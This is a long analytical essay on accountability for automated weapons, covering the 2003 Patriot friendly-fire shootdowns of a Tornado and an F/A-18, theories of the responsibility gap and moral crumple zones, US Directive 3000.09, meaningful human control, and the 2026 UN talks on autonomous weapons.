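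*Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, explains Patriot's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). The Army used automatic mode against ballistic missiles because they arrive too fast for people to manage each step of the engagement.

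On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery began to track a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a board of inquiry found. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough to fit the Tornado's descent.

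The battery also sent the aircraft a coded request to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them and had about one minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died.

The Patriot crew had few ways to discover the mistake. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the aircraft around them, and nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq. The Tornado's encrypted identification signal had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display, so its crew did not know the signal wasn't working.

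The board described the launch as the crew's own act, but the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

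On 2 April, two batteries near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, the batteries and their command centre had all mistaken a Navy F/A-18 for a missile, and each became more confident because the others' reports looked like independent confirmation (Washington Post, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004). Hawley says instead that radar interference created a false missile track. In his account, the interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

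The accounts also differ on the order to fire. According to The Washington Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge there, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. According to Hawley, he either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. A copy of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* supports Hawley's version. It quotes Central Command as saying that the centre ordered a battery "to launch status", in violation of proper procedures.

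If Hawley is right, the safeguard added after the first accident helped cause the second. The second accident was a case of mode confusion, as at Nogales. The tactical director had the authority to order an attack and in effect ordered one without intending to.

### Why the crews trusted the machine

Patriot's error rate was low relative to the number of aircraft it might have seen. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition sorties during the 30-day campaign, so the two shootdowns were one for roughly every 20,000 sorties. But because only nine enemy missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending, even this low rate meant that two of the eleven engagements by American batteries, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

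The board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. It wanted operators to have more control and better information about what was in the airspace. It also criticised the encrypted identification system, which was already well known to have performed poorly in exercises.

Training had made the problem worse. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had become less skilled at keeping track of everything in the air because of a 12-year focus on ballistic missiles. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that an Army board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and concluded that the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced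 people in key positions. The result was automation bias, which researchers had also found in simulators, but in this case the Army had taught it to its crews.

The Army had reason to expect trouble. Operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the developers had not fully corrected the problem and operators' training did not cover it. Hawley had also warned about relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper. He has an interest in showing that he was right, but the test results do not depend on his judgement.

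Nobody was punished for shooting down the Tornado. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's faulty transponder. The British board listed more causes, including Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement and training. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

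In the F/A-18 case, the Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he had not stopped the interceptors after launch, but Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagines a weapon that chooses its own targets and commits what would be a war crime if a person had done it. Its programmers may have warned of the risk and could not have predicted the choice. The commander who sent it did not control the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed, a problem known as the responsibility gap. Since he thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he argues that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

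Uruzgan has no gap of this kind, because people made all the choices. Blame is still hard to assign because each party relied on another. The ground commander relied on the Predator crew's reports, the crew thought the decision to attack was his, and the helicopter crews relied on his clearance, so each has a partial excuse. But people chose to add the word "possible" to a report of children and to leave out that the vehicles seemed to be leaving.

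The Patriot case comes closer to the responsibility gap Sparrow described. His argument has real force for the crew that shot down the Tornado, because it would be unfair to put much blame on people who had one minute, poor communications and orders to trust the software. But others higher up could be held responsible. Sparrow was concerned with machines whose choices nobody could foresee, whereas people had set Patriot's criteria, chosen its operating mode and seen it misclassify aircraft in tests. Perhaps none of them did enough wrong to deserve all the blame for three deaths, but the same is true of many industrial accidents that involve no autonomous machine.

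### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators of automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

The Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director at Karbala for failing to stop two missiles that he had not meant to launch. White's father, relying on what Navy officials had told him, said the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted and accused the board of hindsight bias.

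But the theory predicts the recommendation better than the outcome. Central Command decided against discipline, and several inquiries criticised the system's design and the Army's training of its crews. In the Tornado case, Central Command did protect Patriot's reputation, but it did so by pointing to a fault in the destroyed aircraft, so Patriot's operators did not have to take the blame.

Elish's idea of a crumple zone applies to people blamed for something they could barely control, so it does not fit the Predator crew at Uruzgan well. The crew had more than three hours, and McHale blamed them for what they chose to report, which was under their control. McChrystal also announced penalties for officers well above the operators. The crew did resemble a crumple zone in some ways, since they received McHale's harshest criticism although they neither authorised the attack nor fired. They were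 also working with poor video, and the screeners had no direct line to the ground commander.

### Commanders and designers

Many critics of the idea of a responsibility gap argue that commanders and designers remain responsible because they decide what a system can do, who uses it and under what conditions. This is the most convincing account of who should have been held responsible in the Patriot case. Hawley's 2007 report traces the crews' mistakes to decisions made years earlier by software engineers, trainers and commanders, among others.

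It poorly describes who was held responsible. Central Command announced no penalty for any of these people in the Patriot case. In Uruzgan, commanders were held responsible to some extent, but only through letters. The command posts' failings there, however, do not excuse the pilot, who passed on a weaker version of what the screeners had told him.

Two incidents cannot establish that automation shields people from blame, even though one led to six letters and the other to none. Central Command found that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had followed their rules of engagement, while McHale found that the Predator crew had reported badly. McChrystal had also made protecting civilians central to his strategy, and had tightened the rules on force eight months before the Uruzgan strike.

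One argument against punishing operators is that people who fear for their careers may tell investigators less. The British board said it could not have built such an accurate picture of the Tornado's loss without the US Army's help. White's father did not want the soldiers punished. But if nobody is punished, the organisation has to correct what went wrong. The Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire without its permission, and the Army taught crews to question the software's classifications. Even so, Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not substantially longer than before and that crews still made similar mistakes in tests.

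## Rules on human authority over force

In November 2012, nine years after Patriot shot down the two aircraft, the US Department of Defense wrote a general policy on weapons that select their own targets, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Writing in War on the Rocks, a former Pentagon official whose office later rewrote the directive called it the world's first such policy. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the January 2023 version as the first major update. Scharre led the group that drafted the original.

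According to Lawfare, the directive sets out when a weapon needs an extra review. It does not ban any kind of weapon. The former official recalls that advocacy groups thought the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought the directive banned them.

A third version of the directive is due. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. As of early December, the 2023 version appears to be the latest one available to the public.

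The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", meaning people can monitor it and take corrective action, but it does not mention human judgment over force. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop for those decisions.

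### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies a weapon mainly by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. The definitions below are slightly simplified, and the examples are not from the directive.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator | A drone that circles an area and attacks any radar it detects |
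| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Semi-autonomous | It is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | A missile that homes in on a tank the gunner chose |

A weapon under management by exception therefore counts as autonomous, even though its operator has a veto. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, rank those already selected and time the shot, provided the operator keeps control over target selection.

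The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as six enemy tanks now crossing a bridge, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous. An order to attack any tank of that model makes the weapon autonomous, because a type of tank is not specific enough.

Researcher Heather Roff, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asked whether "select" in the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons really means "detect". The 2023 version defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. If software picks one truck out of twenty and the operator accepts it, it is still unclear which of them selected the target, because both have identified the truck in some sense.

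### Appropriate levels of judgment

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase without clarifying it.

US officials chose "judgment" over "control" because they thought "control" could imply constant human input, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020). The paper distinguishes direct control, such as the ability to override a weapon, from indirect control, which rests on confidence in how the weapon will perform. The directive relies mostly on indirect control, through testing, training and limits set in advance. A commander who carefully chooses the area, time and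 type of target may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody approves each attack.

A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the attack or get more input from an operator. A drone that has lost its link cannot get that input, so under this rule it must end the attack.

The directive requires interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. Interfaces must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions".

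By that standard, the display at the Patriot command centre near Karbala should have made clear that a launcher in automatic mode would fire as soon as it was ready. But the directive sets no pass mark, such as how quickly an operator must be able to stop an attack or how many trained operators must correctly name the active mode.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons must have the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

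Before development, the reviewing officials check the design and the test plans. Before fielding, they check that the weapon, its interface and its training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. They also need evidence from realistic tests, a plan for monitoring the weapon in service and a completed legal review. A weapon they have already approved needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. Drone software can change far more often than these officials could meet, so which updates get a new review depends largely on how the Pentagon interprets "substantially".

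Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The defensive exemptions cover only weapons meant to attack equipment ("materiel"), not people. They depend on the weapon's intended target, so a battery like Patriot would probably qualify when it defends a base against missiles, even though its two worst errors killed people in aircraft. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing, interfaces and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review for urgent military need.

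Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are, because the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Not all ten projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage.

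### Four ways to control an armed vehicle

The table applies the 2023 definitions to four arrangements like those used or tested in Ukraine and the United States. The directive binds only the Pentagon, so applying its definitions to Ukrainian drones is hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Likely category | Senior review? | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot flies an explosive drone by hand into a target | Probably outside the directive, as a manually guided munition | No | Whether a reusable drone that drops bombs counts as a munition |
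| A drone holds a target that its operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No | Whether the operator really chose it, if the drone locks on only after launch |
| A swarm receives an area and a type of target | Autonomous | Yes, unless a defensive exemption applies | Whether the order describes a type of target or one particular group |
| A ground robot fires only on command | Semi-autonomous at most | No | Whether the command reflects any judgment, if software proposed the target |

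Terminal guidance is the easiest case to classify, because the directive lists it as a permitted function of semi-autonomous weapons. The definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do, so a drone that mistakenly switches from a truck to the car beside it is still semi-autonomous. Under the directive, the attack on the car is an unintended engagement, which testing is supposed to make rare.

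A drone that finds its target after launch is harder to classify. The directive accepts such weapons as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected target. Detecting only that target is plausible for a lone tank in a field, but much less so for a truck on a busy road.

The wording of a single order can change the swarm's category. "Attack the column we filmed at the bridge" specifies a particular group, while "attack armoured vehicles north of the river" does not. A weapon that also has an autonomous mode does not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption, so the Pentagon could not avoid review by promising to give only orders that specify a particular group.

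A ground robot with an automatic self-defence mode would also need closer examination. If its operator can intervene, it may shoot down incoming drones under the exemption for protecting unmanned vehicles, but the exemption would not cover shooting at approaching soldiers.

### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions.

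The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Suppose an officer orders a swarm to attack armoured vehicles, and one of them is an ambulance. A swarm that recognises armour but not a red cross fails the tracking condition, because the officer's reasons for attacking do not apply to ambulances. If nobody who designed or used the swarm understood this limitation, it also fails the tracing condition.

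Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, so an autonomous weapon could meet both. A weapon with an "approve" button could still fail both if its operator had no idea how the software worked. The theory is therefore more compatible with the American approach than the slogan suggests. It is harder to satisfy than that approach, though, because the weapon has to respond to the reasons that matter and not just stay within its limits. It is also hard to test, since nobody can list in advance every fact that might give a soldier a reason not to fire.

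British policy has moved from a very demanding definition to a flexible one. According to Air University, the Ministry of Defence in 2011 described autonomous systems as able to understand "higher level intent and direction", a definition hardly any weapon could have met. In its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the ministry opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. This covers design and testing as well as firing, but "context-appropriate" leaves about as much room for interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate".

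China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defines them narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it listed five characteristics, including having no human control during the whole operation and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, adding a stop button would take it out of the category, and even the swarm in the table would probably be acceptable.

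### The UN text and the November conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), the starting point for the 2026 sessions, characterises such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

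Delegations disagreed over the word "identify". The American definition mentions only selecting and engaging targets, and some delegations feared that adding a third verb to the definition would exclude more weapons from it. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, reports that the chair restored the word in this version and added a paragraph to address this concern.

The chair also moved "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, which could make it a new duty. Turkey rejected this reading, according to a United Nations transcript apparently from the group's last session in September. Turkey said the references to control and judgment set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

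According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the experts reached consensus on the elements but left open whether the result would be legally binding. That question went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November.

The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any one of its 128 parties could block the proposal.

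The conference instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may recommend a binding protocol but are not required to. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The committee decides by majority vote and the Geneva conference does not, so this broad support could have little effect there.

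The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), the written statements released after the talks included no such agreement. China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That sentence concerns AI in general, and "human control" could mean anything from approving each shot to being able to shut the system down.

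The United States and China had been more specific in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of their meeting. No comparable written statement exists for conventional drones.

### For and against a binding rule

Even without a dedicated treaty, existing humanitarian law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Britain and Ukraine are parties to that protocol, but the United States is not.

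A commander has to meet most of these duties before launching a weapon that nobody can recall. The longer the weapon searches and the larger its search area, the less the commander can know about what it will encounter. Directive 3000.09 also requires American commanders to use such weapons with "appropriate care", within the rules of engagement and in the way the reviewers approved.

Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law is enough. They also argue that a rule requiring continuous control would favour the side with the better jammer, because jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot. Such a rule might also outlaw defences against missiles that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. A former official writing in War on the Rocks thinks the war in Ukraine has shown that jamming makes AI-enabled weapons necessary.

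Compliance would be difficult to check as well. A drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could quickly turn one into the other. A country that kept to the treaty might then face another country that only claimed to comply.

Supporters reply that existing law was written for people who choose targets. It sets no limit on how long a weapon may search alone or how far it may travel. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Campaigners also worry about criminals and armed groups. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR, as quoted in Mother Jones, that autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or even build.

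The recent history of Directive 3000.09 supports the case for rules firmer than national policy. One memorandum was enough to order a rewrite in 90 days, and a single official can waive the senior review. A treaty would be harder to change, but it would bind only the countries that joined. For example, the United States, Russia and China never signed the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which was negotiated outside the consensus process.

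The objections apply more strongly to a general requirement of "meaningful control", which each army could interpret to suit itself, than to specific limits on area, duration and types of target. Such limits would still allow missile defence, and investigators could check after an attack whether an army had kept to them, even if inspectors could not verify the software beforehand.

### When approval is only a click

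A rule requiring human approval does little to ensure human judgment if operators approve strikes without thinking. The US delegation made this point at the UN talks, saying that an operator "reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little or no judgment (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh).

The directive gives designers a reason to add a button for accepting each target. A swarm that attacks whatever matches a description needs two senior reviews. If an operator has to accept each target, the designers can call the swarm semi-autonomous and skip both reviews, even if each acceptance takes a second. The swarm must still let the operator exercise appropriate judgment, but no senior panel checks that it does.

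The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Israel's targeting in Gaza. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds checking each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli army disputed the account and said that analysts examined targets independently.

The time an approval takes is a poor measure of human control by itself. A drone pilot who has watched a mortar team for an hour may need one second to approve a strike, while the Patriot crew had a minute and almost no useful information. Approval counts as control if the person had enough information to disagree with the machine, enough time to use that information and a real ability to refuse. Separate records could show whether each condition was met.

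| Record | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| The pictures and messages on the operator's screen | Whether the operator could have recognised a mistake |
| The machine's proposal, with its stated reasons and confidence | Whether the operator saw evidence or only a label |
| Times of the proposal, approval and launch, and the operator's other tasks | Whether there was time to think |
| The state of the link and every attempt to cancel | Whether the operator could still stop the attack |
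| The active mode, its limits and who set them | Who made decisions in advance |
| All proposals, including rejected ones | Whether the operator ever disagreed |

The last record can show that an operator habitually approves proposals without checking them, which no single attack would show. If tests have found that one in ten of a system's proposals is wrong, then about 20 of every 200 should be wrong. An operator who caught even half of those errors would reject about ten, so approving 200 in a row strongly suggests that nobody was checking. Frequent rejections are weaker evidence of careful checking, since operators in the ground robot experiments also overruled good suggestions. Commanders could find out more by inserting false proposals during exercises and counting how many the operators caught.

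Directive 3000.09 requires that relevant personnel be able to audit a system's technologies and data sources, but it does not list what the system must record for each attack. At Uruzgan, records of typed messages and radio calls showed that the report of children had been weakened, but the transcripts were too incomplete to confirm the ground commander's account.
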